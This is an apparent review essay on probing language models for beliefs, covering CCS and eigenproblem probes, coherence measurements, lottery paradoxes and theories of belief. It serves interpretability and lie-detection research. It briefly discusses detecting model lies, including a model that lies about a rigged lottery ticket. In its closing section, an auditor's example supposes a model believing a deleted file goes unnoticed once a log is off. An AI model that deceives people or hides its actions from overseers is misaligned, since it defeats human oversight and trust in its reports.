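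Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text matched, rather than the model's representation of Alice's beliefs. A probe for the model's own beliefs about the contrast pairs could also give the same answers. The prompt says that everyone copies Alice's answers, and then asks "What do you think?" The contrast pairs end in "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". If the speaker copies Alice like everyone else, her opinion determines which of these sentences is true.

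A third experiment has the same problem. In its prompt, Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers for these texts while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly remained accurate. But each contrast pair ended with a statement of what Alice says, and for texts about companies she says the wrong answer.

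Laurito and colleagues found weaker effects on newer models. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion, although their average accuracy on sentiment was only 56%. The company experiment did not replicate on any of the three models they tried. The random-word experiment is therefore the clearest evidence that CCS can find something other than belief, but it also uses the least realistic distraction.

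### What the comparison with PCA shows

On ordinary prompts, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the consistency condition has little effect, because they think PCA ignores it.

This goes too far, because PCA worked on the differences between the halves of contrast pairs. Let s₊ and s₋ be the scores of the two halves along some direction. After normalisation each averages zero, so the variance of their difference is the average of

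(s₊ − s₋)² = s₊² + s₋² − 2s₊s₋

Laurito and colleagues observe that the two squares measure confidence, since they are large when the scores are far from zero. The last term measures consistency, since it adds to the total when the scores have opposite signs. PCA therefore rewards roughly the same things as CCS. Their agreement shows that the exact loss matters little, but it doesn't show that consistency is unimportant.

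### CCS as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined what each part of the CCS loss contributes. On five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7B, its average accuracy was 87% to 100%. With only the confidence loss it was 81% to 100%, and with only the consistency loss it was 60% to 70%. When they replaced the confidence loss with a combination of two other ways to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input, accuracy was still only 58% to 74%, so the confidence loss must do more than prevent that output.

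Their explanation is that consistency is easy to achieve along a direction in which the activations hardly vary. If every score is close to zero, the scores of any two halves add up to almost zero. The confidence loss counteracts this by favouring directions with a lot of variation, whether or not the variation has anything to do with truth. Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should instead look for relative consistency, meaning that the sum of the two scores varies little compared with the scores themselves. One way to measure this is by subtraction:

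(s₊ + s₋)² − (s₊² + s₋²) = 2s₊s₋

The best direction makes the average of this quantity as negative as possible. Finding it is an eigenproblem, a standard problem in linear algebra. The solution is a list of perpendicular directions, each with a number called its eigenvalue, which here measures how strongly the two halves contrast along that direction.

The method needs no random starting weights, so it gives the same result every time. On one dataset of sentence pairs, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the starting weights, while the eigenproblem gave 82%. The eigenproblem also favors certainty somewhat less. A pair with two scores of zero adds nothing to the total, so the method does not penalize a model for lacking a belief about the number of stars in the Milky Way. However, it produces scores, not probabilities.

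The eigenvalues also show whether a dataset isolates a single feature, in which case only one should stand out. One did for a set of product reviews, but two did for COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects. Schouten and Bloem looked at the COPA examples with the most extreme scores and found that the first direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. Predictions based on this direction were right 53% of the time, compared with 70% for the second direction.

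But Schouten and Bloem had to inspect examples and check labels to tell which direction was which, because the eigenvalues don't identify them. Suppose the activations in the "Banana" example had a fourth number, 0.5 when the text describes the review correctly and −0.5 when it doesn't. The product s₊s₋ is −1 for the combination of word and label but only −0.25 for truth, so the combination ranks first. Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing the variances instead of subtracting them, which removes the advantage of larger features. The combination and truth would then tie in this example, because the two halves' scores add up to zero for both.

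### Whether more logic would help

Burns and colleagues suggest adding more consistency constraints as one straightforward way to improve CCS. These constraints would exclude some rival features, including several that critics of CCS have proposed.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that properties like "true and easy to verify" satisfy the laws of probability, because the probability that a statement is true and easy to verify, plus the probability that it is false or not easy to verify, is always 1. That is correct, but CCS compares a statement with its negation. "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" is not easy to verify, and neither is its negation. A probe for "true and easy to verify" would give both a 0 and have a consistency loss of 1. It would satisfy CCS only on a dataset where every question was easy to check. Since CCS needs no labels, researchers can rule out this probe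 by adding harder questions. But this would also rule out a probe that correctly reported that the model believes neither statement.

The feature "believed by most people" is another candidate. Suppose that one of three people believes both A and B, another believes only A, and the third believes only B. Then most believe A and most believe B, but only one believes "A and B". Requiring conjunction closure rules this feature out, but it also rules out threshold belief, because A and B can each meet a threshold that "A and B" does not.

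Logical tests cannot rule out that a feature tracks "true in story w", where w is a complete and consistent description of a possible world. Herrmann and Levinstein give truth at a particular world as an example of a structure that satisfies coherence. They expect many rival structures to remain even if researchers check more kinds of logical combinations.

The three-ticket lottery shows that what is true in a story can satisfy closure and consistency better than a model's beliefs do. Suppose a model knows the rules and has read a story about the draw in which ticket 2 wins. The table compares what is true in the story with the model's credences and with its beliefs at a threshold of 0.6.

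| Statement | True in the story | Credence | Threshold belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 will lose | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ticket 2 will lose | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ticket 3 will lose | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Tickets 1 and 3 will both lose | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Exactly one ticket will win | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The story's values have a CCS loss of zero and obey conjunction closure and joint consistency. The credences have a nonzero confidence loss, and the threshold beliefs violate closure. A search for confident, closed answers would therefore select the story over either description of the model's beliefs, even though the story has a two-thirds chance of being wrong about the winner.

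Replacing closure with the laws of probability would stop the search from rejecting the credences, but it would not exclude the story. A truth assignment is a special case of coherent credences, with all the weight on one world, so every complete, consistent story obeys any law that all coherent credences obey. The rules of this lottery allow three such stories, one for each possible winner, and logic alone does not determine which one is true.

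Actual stories are incomplete. A novel may never mention whether a character has a sister, and then neither "she has a sister" nor its negation is true in the novel. Questions about such gaps could show that a probe tracks what is true in a story rather than what the model believes, unless the model fills the gaps with guesses.

### Other people's beliefs

A more worrying possibility is that a consistent feature represents what somebody else believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that representing other people's beliefs would help a model predict text on the internet, which comes from people with different politics, cultures and superstitions. A careful person's beliefs are about as consistent as a model's own, so we cannot use consistency to tell whose beliefs a feature represents.

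Burns has suggested that there may be only a few such features, in which case researchers could find them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be a great many. Their post describes a failed attempt to find one. They wrote statements that tied a political position to mistaken beliefs, hoping that CCS would discover the beliefs of people who hold that position, but the probes were mostly inaccurate and inconsistent with one another. Most of the researchers remained 90% to 95% confident in the hypothesis, and one was 75% confident.

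Better evidence comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They used labelled data to train probes on Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model. The data included prompts to give the opposite of every real answer, so that the probe would learn to detect facts and not just the expected reply. They then gave the model conversations in which it appeared to have made strange claims, such as that it was a god. The probe still classified general science questions correctly, but its values for questions related to the conversation reversed. When they gave the model an argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the values switched back and forth with the speaker.

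A science fiction story the model had apparently written on request had much less effect on the probe. This suggests that the probe did not simply track what was true in the most recent text. Lampinen and colleagues think it tracked the role the model was playing. They also tried CCS, which usually did better than chance when there was no preceding conversation, but worse than chance on questions related to a preceding conversation.

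The conversation may instead have changed what the model believed. The accuracy of its own answers to questions about chakras also fell from 78% to 0%. The switching during the argument counts against this explanation, since people do not normally change their beliefs each time the other side speaks. But if the model does have a stable belief underneath the role, this probe did not find it.

### Evidence that could separate the candidates

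Researchers can start by testing a probe on questions where the model's beliefs should differ from the other things the probe might be tracking. If Alice is wrong about a review, or a story contradicts a well-known fact, a probe that tracks the model's beliefs should give a different answer from one that tracks Alice's opinion or what is true in the story. This test can only rule out alternatives that researchers have thought of. It also requires some independent idea of what the model believes, which is easiest to get for simple facts.

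Researchers can also change the feature and see what the model does. In the lottery example, they could alter the activations so that the feature marks ticket 2 as a loser. If the feature represents what happens in the story, the model should retell the story differently but give the same advice about which tickets to buy. If it represents belief, the advice should change. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief is that the model uses the representation in this way. Researchers would need to repeat the test in different contexts, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

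A third kind of evidence comes from models whose beliefs researchers have deliberately changed, such as the 13 that Cooney used to test lie detectors. If training has given a model a false belief, a probe for belief should match that belief rather than the truth. But it is hard to confirm that the training worked. The most successful detector, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, read the same written reasoning that Cooney had used to confirm the beliefs. Cooney attributes part of its success to this overlap.

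Finally, researchers could look for a difference between how a model stores its own knowledge and how it stores the beliefs it attributes to others. Farquhar and colleagues say that finding such a difference would make them more optimistic about methods based on consistency, and they think it moderately plausible that one exists. They add that it is less likely if everything a language model writes imitates somebody. In that case, the model might store the views of the assistant it usually plays the same way it stores Alice's.

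## Incoherence in real models and where it comes from

When a language model appears to hold inconsistent beliefs, there are at least four possible explanations. It may tolerate small risks of error, believing of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose while also believing that one will win. It may not have done enough computation to notice that its beliefs conflict. It may hold one belief in one context and a conflicting belief in another. Or its beliefs may be consistent and the readout faulty.

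The lottery and preface paradoxes describe only the inconsistency that comes from tolerating small risks. Each explanation of inconsistency predicts a different way to remove it.

| Source | Can it produce belief in both p and not-p? | What should remove the inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of small risks | No | A threshold above (n − 1)/n, for n beliefs |
| Limited computation | Yes | More reasoning |
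| Belief divided between contexts | Yes | Asking all the questions in one context |
| Faulty readout | Yes | A better readout of the same model |

A lottery effect can't explain why a model believes both a statement and its negation, because coherent credences in the two can't both exceed 1/2. It also can't explain why a model believes a statement but not something that follows from that statement alone.

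### How incoherent current models are

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models a share's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. They asked each question in a separate session, then calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers.

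In one case, the answers were 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for "a small fall or a small rise". The first two add up to only 0.7833. Someone who bought a $1 bet on each of the first two events and sold a $1 bet on the third would gain about 3.3 cents whatever happened, or 1.1 cents per dollar at stake. This profit per dollar also measures how far the answers are from being coherent, in that changing each of them by at most 0.011 would make them coherent.

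The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. None of the other models, which included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, was more coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

Simple negation may no longer be difficult for strong models. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found that GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 1 almost perfectly, but that the model still sometimes judged a conjunction to be more probable than one of its parts. A lottery effect can't explain this error, because a conjunction entails each of its parts and so can't be more probable than any of them.

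*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that consistency did not improve with size alone. Further training on code and mathematics did improve it, although the models trained this way also made more logical errors.

Researchers usually judge a model's confidence by its calibration, which can hide incoherence. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and always reports 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it gives incompatible answers to the same question on two occasions, its confidence in them adds up to 140%.

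Matta and colleagues built the CoherenceBench tests to measure calibration and coherence separately. They compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version further trained on human preferences. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325 with the extra training, but violations of the product rule for conjunctions grew by 15%. Telling a smaller Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 but hardly changed its sensitivity to rewording.

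Matta and colleagues' results show that calibration can improve while coherence stays the same or gets worse. They also conclude that common ways of improving calibration leave violations of the probability axioms unchanged. This is too strong, because thinking step by step also reduced the smaller model's average violation of the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144.

Training can also target coherence directly. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou penalized a model for giving probabilities that a bettor could exploit. This improved coherence more than training the model to give accurate probabilities on labeled questions.

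### Faulty readout

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that readouts cause some of the inconsistency. Its 160 items each have three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In most items, the labels describe whether one sentence makes another definitely true, definitely false or neither. Each label has two questions, "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gives 480 pairs.

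The experiments used two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B's answers. The first-token readout was the probability that the model's reply would begin with "yes", and the other was a probability that the model wrote as a number. The experiments also tested Jev, a specialised model that returns probabilities instead of text.

| Readout | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
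|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |

The two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B erred in opposite directions on the same questions. That would not happen if both had correctly read the same incoherent beliefs, so Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the readout.

The 196 pairs with two "no" answers may reflect uncertainty rather than incoherence. Someone unsure about a label might answer "no" to both questions, meaning only that she believes neither statement. But an undecided model should also state probabilities near 0.5, and 70% of the stated probabilities were either 0.05 or 0.95. This is some evidence against uncertainty as the explanation, unless the stated probabilities were themselves overconfident.

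Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Tolerance of small risks cannot explain this, because that tolerance affects which statements a model believes, not its credences.

Jev gave too much probability to statements that named a single label, averaging 0.38 instead of 1/3, and too little to statements of the form "the label is either X or Y", averaging 0.62 instead of 2/3. These errors cancel almost exactly when the probability of one label is added to the probability of "either of the other two", so a test that used only such pairs would miss the bias. Repeating the same questions gave nearly the same answers, so random variation explains only a small part of Jev's incoherence.

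Matta and colleagues used a third kind of readout, in which they asked the model each question 16 times and took the share of matching answers as its confidence. They tested two-step questions such as "Which river flows through the city where Mozart was born?" Once the city is identified as Salzburg, only the second step remains, so the model's confidence should not fall, but it fell in 31% of cases.

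They attribute these violations to the model, but they also propose blaming a model's beliefs only if the readout gives the same result when the question is reworded. This readout fails that test, since rewording changed it by 0.163 on average. The readout also assumes that how often a model gives an answer matches its confidence in that answer, but a person who is 60% confident of an answer may give it every time. With only 16 samples, chance could also produce some of the apparent violations.

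When Matta and colleagues instead asked the model to state its confidence, violations on the two-step questions fell to 4.9%, because the model was nearly always close to certain. On another set of questions, its stated confidence in mutually exclusive answers should have added up to 1, but the total was off by about 5 on average. Near-certainty about almost every answer can therefore make a readout pass one coherence test and fail another.

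Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against the four criteria for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing their activations along the probe's direction reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied data also found directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. These results give some support to the view that models have something like beliefs. The moderate coherence, however, could come from a moderately coherent model or from a coherent model and an imperfect probe.

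Poulis and colleagues' findings suggest that some apparent incoherence may come from the probe. They found that the direction that best separates true from false statements depends on the layer, the type of task and the prompt. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct changed the direction, and could help a probe trained on one factual task work on others. Bao and colleagues found that probes can transfer from simple statements to compound ones, but researchers can't take this for granted. If a model represents the truth of two related statements along different directions, a single probe may show a conflict that isn't there.

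### Limited computation

The standard theory of credence assumes that a believer is logically omniscient, or certain of every logical and mathematical truth. This follows from treating credences as weights on possible worlds, because a logical truth holds in every world and so gets a credence of 1. For the same reason, someone who is certain of a set of axioms must be certain of every theorem that follows from them.

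No real person is logically omniscient. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, describes someone who says she is more confident that the 12th digit of pi is greater than 3 than that it is smaller. If she has not worked out the digit, a credence of 0.6 seems sensible, because six of the ten digits are greater than 3. A theory that assumes logical omniscience requires a credence of 1, because the digit is necessarily greater than 3. Schwarz's other examples include miscounting one's change and making a stupid move in chess. He adds that "credence" is a theoretical term and that we observe only what people say and do. For language models, too, we observe behavior rather than credences.

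More computing power would not completely solve the problem. Fifty yes-or-no statements have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of answers, or about a million billion. A model's credence in one statement is the total probability of the combinations in which that statement is true. Some methods can avoid adding up every combination in certain cases, but no known method is fast in all cases.

A puzzle with many yes-or-no variables shows why. Suppose a believer treats each variable as an independent coin toss. Her credence that the variables satisfy all of the puzzle's conditions is above 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always calculate such credences quickly could therefore quickly tell whether any such puzzle has a solution, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

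Farquhar and colleagues object to the assumption that a model's knowledge takes the form of coherent credences, because even approximating the probabilities of individual statements is NP-hard in general. They suspect it would be easier to build a superintelligence that could dominate the world than one with a mostly coherent picture of it. If they are right, we should expect even the most capable models to be somewhat incoherent.

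The argument is much weaker for simple cases. Checking whether credences in p and not-p sum to 1 takes a single addition. But a model that gets the two questions in separate sessions cannot check one answer against the other. It has to estimate the same probability twice from different wordings, and if it uses shortcuts, the estimates may differ.

Some experiments suggest that limited computation causes some of the incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar told GPT-OSS-120B how many of the 60 past returns fell into each range, its answers became more coherent. These counts added no new information, since the model already had the returns. Telling the model to do the counting itself made its answers much less coherent. Both results make sense if the model makes mistakes when counting 60 numbers.

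Andrews and Sarkar also found more incoherence when they asked about events with more logical connections, such as the returns on two related days. In one comparison they kept the number of questions the same, but the answers to the more connected set had to satisfy one extra equation. This gave the model another way to be incoherent, so the result doesn't show that the connections were harder for it to compute.

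Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small language models on artificial texts. The models were inconsistent at first but gradually became more coherent as they trained on texts they had generated themselves. These texts contained no new evidence, so training on them may have helped the models work out the consequences of what they had already learned.

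A model may look incoherent to a probe because it hasn't finished computing. Poulis and colleagues' probes worked on simple statements about cities from an early layer, but only in later layers on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Arithmetic statements also took more layers. At a middle layer, researchers might therefore find that a model represents Munich and Dortmund as in Germany and the other three cities as elsewhere, but find no sign that it represents the statement about exactly two cities as true. Some of these gaps may close a few layers later.

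### Belief divided between contexts

In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis described an inconsistency in his own beliefs. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. At least one of these beliefs had to be false. If he was confident of each, he could not justify holding all three by accepting a small risk of error in each, because coherent credences in three inconsistent statements cannot all be above 2/3.

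Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. He never used all three beliefs at once, so he did not notice the conflict. Robert Stalnaker used the same idea in 1984 to explain why people fail to draw conclusions from what they believe. A person may have one premise available in one situation and the other in a different situation, and never put them together. Conjunction closure then fails even if the person is certain of both premises.

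In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) develop this into a theory of decisions. They represent a state of mind with several sets of credences instead of one, and each set applies under a particular condition. For example, a man might answer "yes" at once when asked whether his neighbor is called Ruth, but fail to recall her name when he wants to introduce her. One set of credences applies when he hears the name, and another when he has to recall it.

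The main objection is that fragmentation cannot explain ignorance of a single logical truth. If the credences within each fragment are coherent, every fragment gives a credence of 1 to the fact that the 12th digit of pi is greater than 3, however many fragments there are. Stalnaker replies that people who are unsure about mathematics are really unsure what a sentence means. Elga and Rayo instead require each fragment to include only the logical information that is obvious under its condition, with more becoming available as the person's attention shifts. This is more plausible, but it needs an account of what is obvious, which seems to depend on computation. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* therefore distinguishes fragmentation from a rival approach to people's limited access to information.

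Context affects language models' answers. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to their questions, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most notes made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. In one of the most disruptive notes, the writer said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

Fragmentation could explain why the answers changed when the researchers added a note. But they measured incoherence among answers to 14 questions that all came with the same note, so the note can't have made the model answer some questions from one fragment and some from another. A defender could say that each question activates its own fragment, but then the theory would be compatible with any set of answers. A simpler explanation for the incoherence with the 70% note is that the note may pull every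 answer towards 0.7, including those for an event and its negation, which should add up to 1.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions together, the incoherence almost disappeared. Lewis's account would predict this, because asking the questions together brings the conflicting beliefs together. Limited computation explains the result equally well, since the model can check each answer against the others. The model may also have adjusted its numbers so that they looked consistent, without settling what it believes. It would be useful to know whether it kept to the adjusted answers in later, separate sessions. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that for Jev, asking all ten questions about an item in a single request made no difference.

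A probe's reading of a sentence can change between contexts without the model being inconsistent. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues distinguish three things a probe might measure when one sentence follows another. Suppose the first sentence is "December is during the winter for New York" and the second is "In New York, days are shortest in December".

- A prior belief about the second sentence ignores the first.
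- A conditional belief takes the first sentence to be true, whatever the model thinks of it.
- A marginal belief takes into account how likely the model thinks the first sentence is.

A probe of conditional belief should give the second sentence a lower value after a text that says the first is incorrect. The model would not be contradicting itself, just as someone who expects rain doesn't contradict herself by saying what she would do if it stayed dry.

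But the probes also reacted to text that should have made no difference. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues replaced the first sentence with random characters or an unrelated sentence. For probes trained without a preceding sentence, this often changed the output about as much as the relevant sentence did. For probes trained with one, the effect on science questions was roughly half or two thirds as large.

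The probe could still have caused this, so they also changed the model's activations. Moving the representation of the first sentence away from "true" lowered the values of sentences that followed from it by up to about ten percentage points. The direction therefore seems to affect the model's own inferences. This makes it more likely that some of the sensitivity to irrelevant text is in the model too, although the experiment did not test that directly.

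### How to find a real lottery effect

None of these studies shows a clear lottery effect. Most measure violations of the probability axioms, and rational tolerance of small risks does not cause such violations. To find one, researchers would need to use statements with known probabilities and measure the model's threshold for belief.

Researchers could measure the threshold with simple questions about chance. For example, someone draws a ball at random from an urn of 100, and the model has to say whether the ball is red. It may answer "yes", "no" or "can't say". The instructions could award one point for a correct answer, deduct nine for a wrong one and give nothing for "can't say". As in Easwaran's scoring, these points set the threshold, here 0.9. If the model follows the incentive, it should switch from "can't say" to "yes" at around 90 red balls, but researchers should check where it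 actually switches.

Suppose that the measured threshold is 0.9. The researchers could then ask about lotteries of different sizes, each with exactly one winner.

| Statement | Probability | Should the model believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 will lose (5 tickets) | 0.80 | No |
| Ticket 1 will lose (20 tickets) | 0.95 | Yes |
| Tickets 1, 2 and 3 will all lose (20 tickets) | 0.85 | No |
| All the tickets will lose (20 tickets) | 0 | No |
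| One ticket will win (20 tickets) | 1 | Yes |

A model with a real lottery effect would believe, for each of the 20 tickets, that it will lose, and would also believe that one of them will win. It would not do the same with five tickets, and it would never believe both a statement and its negation. The inconsistency should persist when the researchers reword the questions, ask them all together or give the model more time to reason, because it does not result from a mistake.

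Some models may refuse to say that a lottery ticket will lose because people often refuse to. The researchers should therefore include a version of the preface paradox. They could give the model 60 records from a source that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The probability that at least one record is wrong is also about 95%. If a probability above 0.9 counts as belief, the model should believe each record and also that at least one is wrong.

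Finally, the researchers could change the penalty. If a wrong answer loses 19 points instead of nine, the threshold should rise to 0.95, and the smallest lottery in which the model believes that each ticket will lose should grow from about ten tickets to about 20. Researchers could also run a probe that wasn't trained to be consistent on these questions, to see whether its values change at the threshold or follow the probabilities. A faulty readout might produce inconsistent beliefs about a lottery, but it would be unlikely to produce them at exactly the size calculated from the penalty.

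## Which theory of belief should guide a probe

To tell whether a probe has found a model's beliefs, researchers need a standard for what counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for judging whether a representation inside a model qualifies.

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions that the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: credences obey the axioms of probability, and binary beliefs are "logically consistent or near enough".
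- Uniformity: one method of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to output.

A representation can meet each criterion to some degree. Coherence is the criterion that depends most on the theory of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it partly on the basis of what researchers want from a measurement. If a probe shows that a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, researchers want to infer that it disbelieves the negation. If the probe gave very different values to two sentences with the same meaning, researchers couldn't tell what the model believed. These are good reasons to require consistency between a few closely related statements, but not across a hundred separate beliefs.

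### How near is near enough?

We can measure how close a person's beliefs are to consistency by counting how many she would have to drop to make them consistent. Someone who believes of each of 100 lottery tickets that it will lose, and also believes that one of them will win, would have to drop only one of her 101 beliefs. Someone whose 101 beliefs include two that contradict each other would also have to drop only one, even though she has simply made a mistake.

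A better test is whether coherent credences could produce the beliefs. Researchers choose a threshold, then look for coherent credences that put every believed statement at or above it and every other tested statement below it. The beliefs about the 100 tickets pass at any threshold up to 0.99, but two contradictory beliefs fail at every threshold above 0.5. A computer can run this test quickly if the statements distinguish only a few possible worlds.

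For credences, the natural measure is the smallest change that would make them coherent, which Andrews and Sarkar measured by betting against models.

### The same statements, honest or not

Lie detection shows why the choice of theory matters. Suppose a model says of each ticket in a 100-ticket lottery that the ticket will lose, but denies that all of them will lose. It knows that the lottery is fair and has one winner, so its credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.99. A second model says the same things, but knows that the organisers have rigged the draw so that ticket 37 will win. The second model is lying about ticket 37, and a lie detector should be able to distinguish it from the honest model.

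A probe that has to label every statement true or false, and follow the rules of the lottery, must label one ticket as the winner. The detector will therefore flag one statement from each model. The flagged ticket may be the right one for the lying model, but the detector's output doesn't show that the flag on the honest model is baseless.

A detector can make a similar mistake by scoring a long answer as a single statement. The honest model would then look dishonest, because its credence that everything it said is true is 0. The author in the preface paradox would look dishonest for the same reason. Detectors should therefore score claims separately.

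Allowing the probe to abstain removes the false accusation, but theories of belief differ on when it should abstain, as two more cases show. In one, a reliable source leaves a model 97% confident that the draw is rigged and ticket 37 will win, but the model says the ticket will lose. In the other, the lottery is fair and Ben holds 97 of the 100 tickets, but a model says he will not win. The table shows what a detector would report if it flagged a statement whenever the model believed the opposite.

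| Theory | Honest model | Knows ticket 37 will win | 97% sure of ticket 37 | Ben has 97 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief as certainty | No lie | Lie | No lie | No lie |
| Smith's normic support | No lie | Lie | Lie | No lie |
| Credence of at least 0.95 | No lie | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| Stable belief, asking which ticket will win | No lie | Lie | Lie | No lie |
| Stable belief, one yes-or-no question at a time | No lie | Lie | Lie | Lie |
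| Credence alone (lowest credence in any statement) | 0.99 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

None of these theories implies that the honest model is lying. A stricter detector would also flag statements that the model merely does not believe. It would flag all 100 of the honest model's statements about individual tickets under the certainty view, under normic support, and under stability theory when the question is which ticket will win. It would flag none of them with a threshold of 0.95, but all of them with a threshold of 0.995.

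Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* describes a related dispute about assertion. Many philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know, and on most views nobody knows before a fair draw that a particular lottery ticket will lose. Others think people may give the most likely answer. Under the stricter rule, the honest model shouldn't say flatly that the ticket will lose, but it isn't lying if it does. It could fix this by adding "almost certainly".

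### Whether coherence applies to language models

All of this assumes that it makes sense to require coherence of a language model. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that coherence norms apply to models trained for truthfulness, but not in general to models that have only learned to predict text. Belief, unlike imagination, aims at truth. It is a mistake to believe falsely that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, but not to imagine it. If a model has only learned to predict text, the function of its internal states is to fit that text, which is full of contradictions. Further training that rewards truthfulness can give those states the function of being true.

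One argument that credences should be coherent relies on a proof by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation. Whichever is true, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 in each would reduce the total to 0.50 in either case. All incoherent sets of credences, and only those, can be made more accurate in this way whatever the facts are.

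Their argument for logical consistency is weaker. They argue that inconsistent beliefs conflict with the aim of truth, but Easwaran's scoring of the three-ticket lottery showed that someone who cares only about truth can do well with jointly inconsistent beliefs. So the aim of truth supports coherent credences but not joint consistency.

Hofweber and colleagues also point out that contradictions in the training text could explain a model's inconsistency. Researchers would have to control the number of contradictions in the text to distinguish this from a failure of rationality. In a companion study that did so, the model's probabilities appeared to vary with the degree of incoherence in its training text.

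Goldstein argues that no amount of training will make a next-word predictor perfectly coherent. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a model asked whether each statement is true gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". If it always outputs the likelier answer, it denies A, denies B and affirms "A or B". This is an uneven lottery with three outcomes (A, B and neither), and threshold belief allows the same inconsistency at any threshold above 0.5 and up to 0.6.

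But the problem also affects the probabilities a model states, and the lottery doesn't justify it there. Suppose the model is unsure which of three sets of probabilities is correct.

| Probability that this set is correct | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most likely answer is 30% for A and 40% for B. It is also 30% for "A or B", because two of the three sets give that figure. At these prices, the model would buy a $100 bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, then sell a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happened. A sensible person would instead average the three sets, which gives coherent answers of 21%, 25% and 46%.

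A model could do the same by working out the average before it answers and then giving nearly all its probability to "21%". Goldstein doubts that training would produce this, because the text a model learns from contains varied answers and training discourages extreme predictions. Even if he is right, the incoherence may be very small, as it was for the most coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's tests.

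Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, argues in an online essay that researchers need some standard of rationality, even though neither people nor models fully meet one. Any behavior fits some combination of beliefs and desires, however strange, so saying that a model has beliefs is informative only if we specify how beliefs, statements and choices should fit together. If we require beliefs to be jointly consistent, however, the honest lottery model will wrongly look confused.

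### Closed belief

The best reason to look for closed beliefs is that researchers want to combine the beliefs they find. Suppose a probe shows that a model believes both that a log is switched off and that nobody will notice a deleted file if the log is off. An auditor would like to infer that the model believes nobody will notice. She can if the model's beliefs are closed, but if they are threshold beliefs, modus ponens can fail and the inference may be wrong.

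Closure is also easy to test, at least for threshold beliefs. Flaminio and colleagues note that such beliefs are closed under all logical consequences exactly when they are closed under conjunction, so researchers only need to check whether a model that believes two claims also believes their conjunction.

It is hard to find an account of logically closed belief that suits this purpose. If belief requires certainty, a probe would not flag a model that was 97% sure its statement was false. If belief requires normic support, the probe would flag that model when its confidence came from a reliable source, but it would not flag the model that said Ben would not win. The model would also have to represent which possibilities need more explanation than others, which a probe for truth or probability does not measure.

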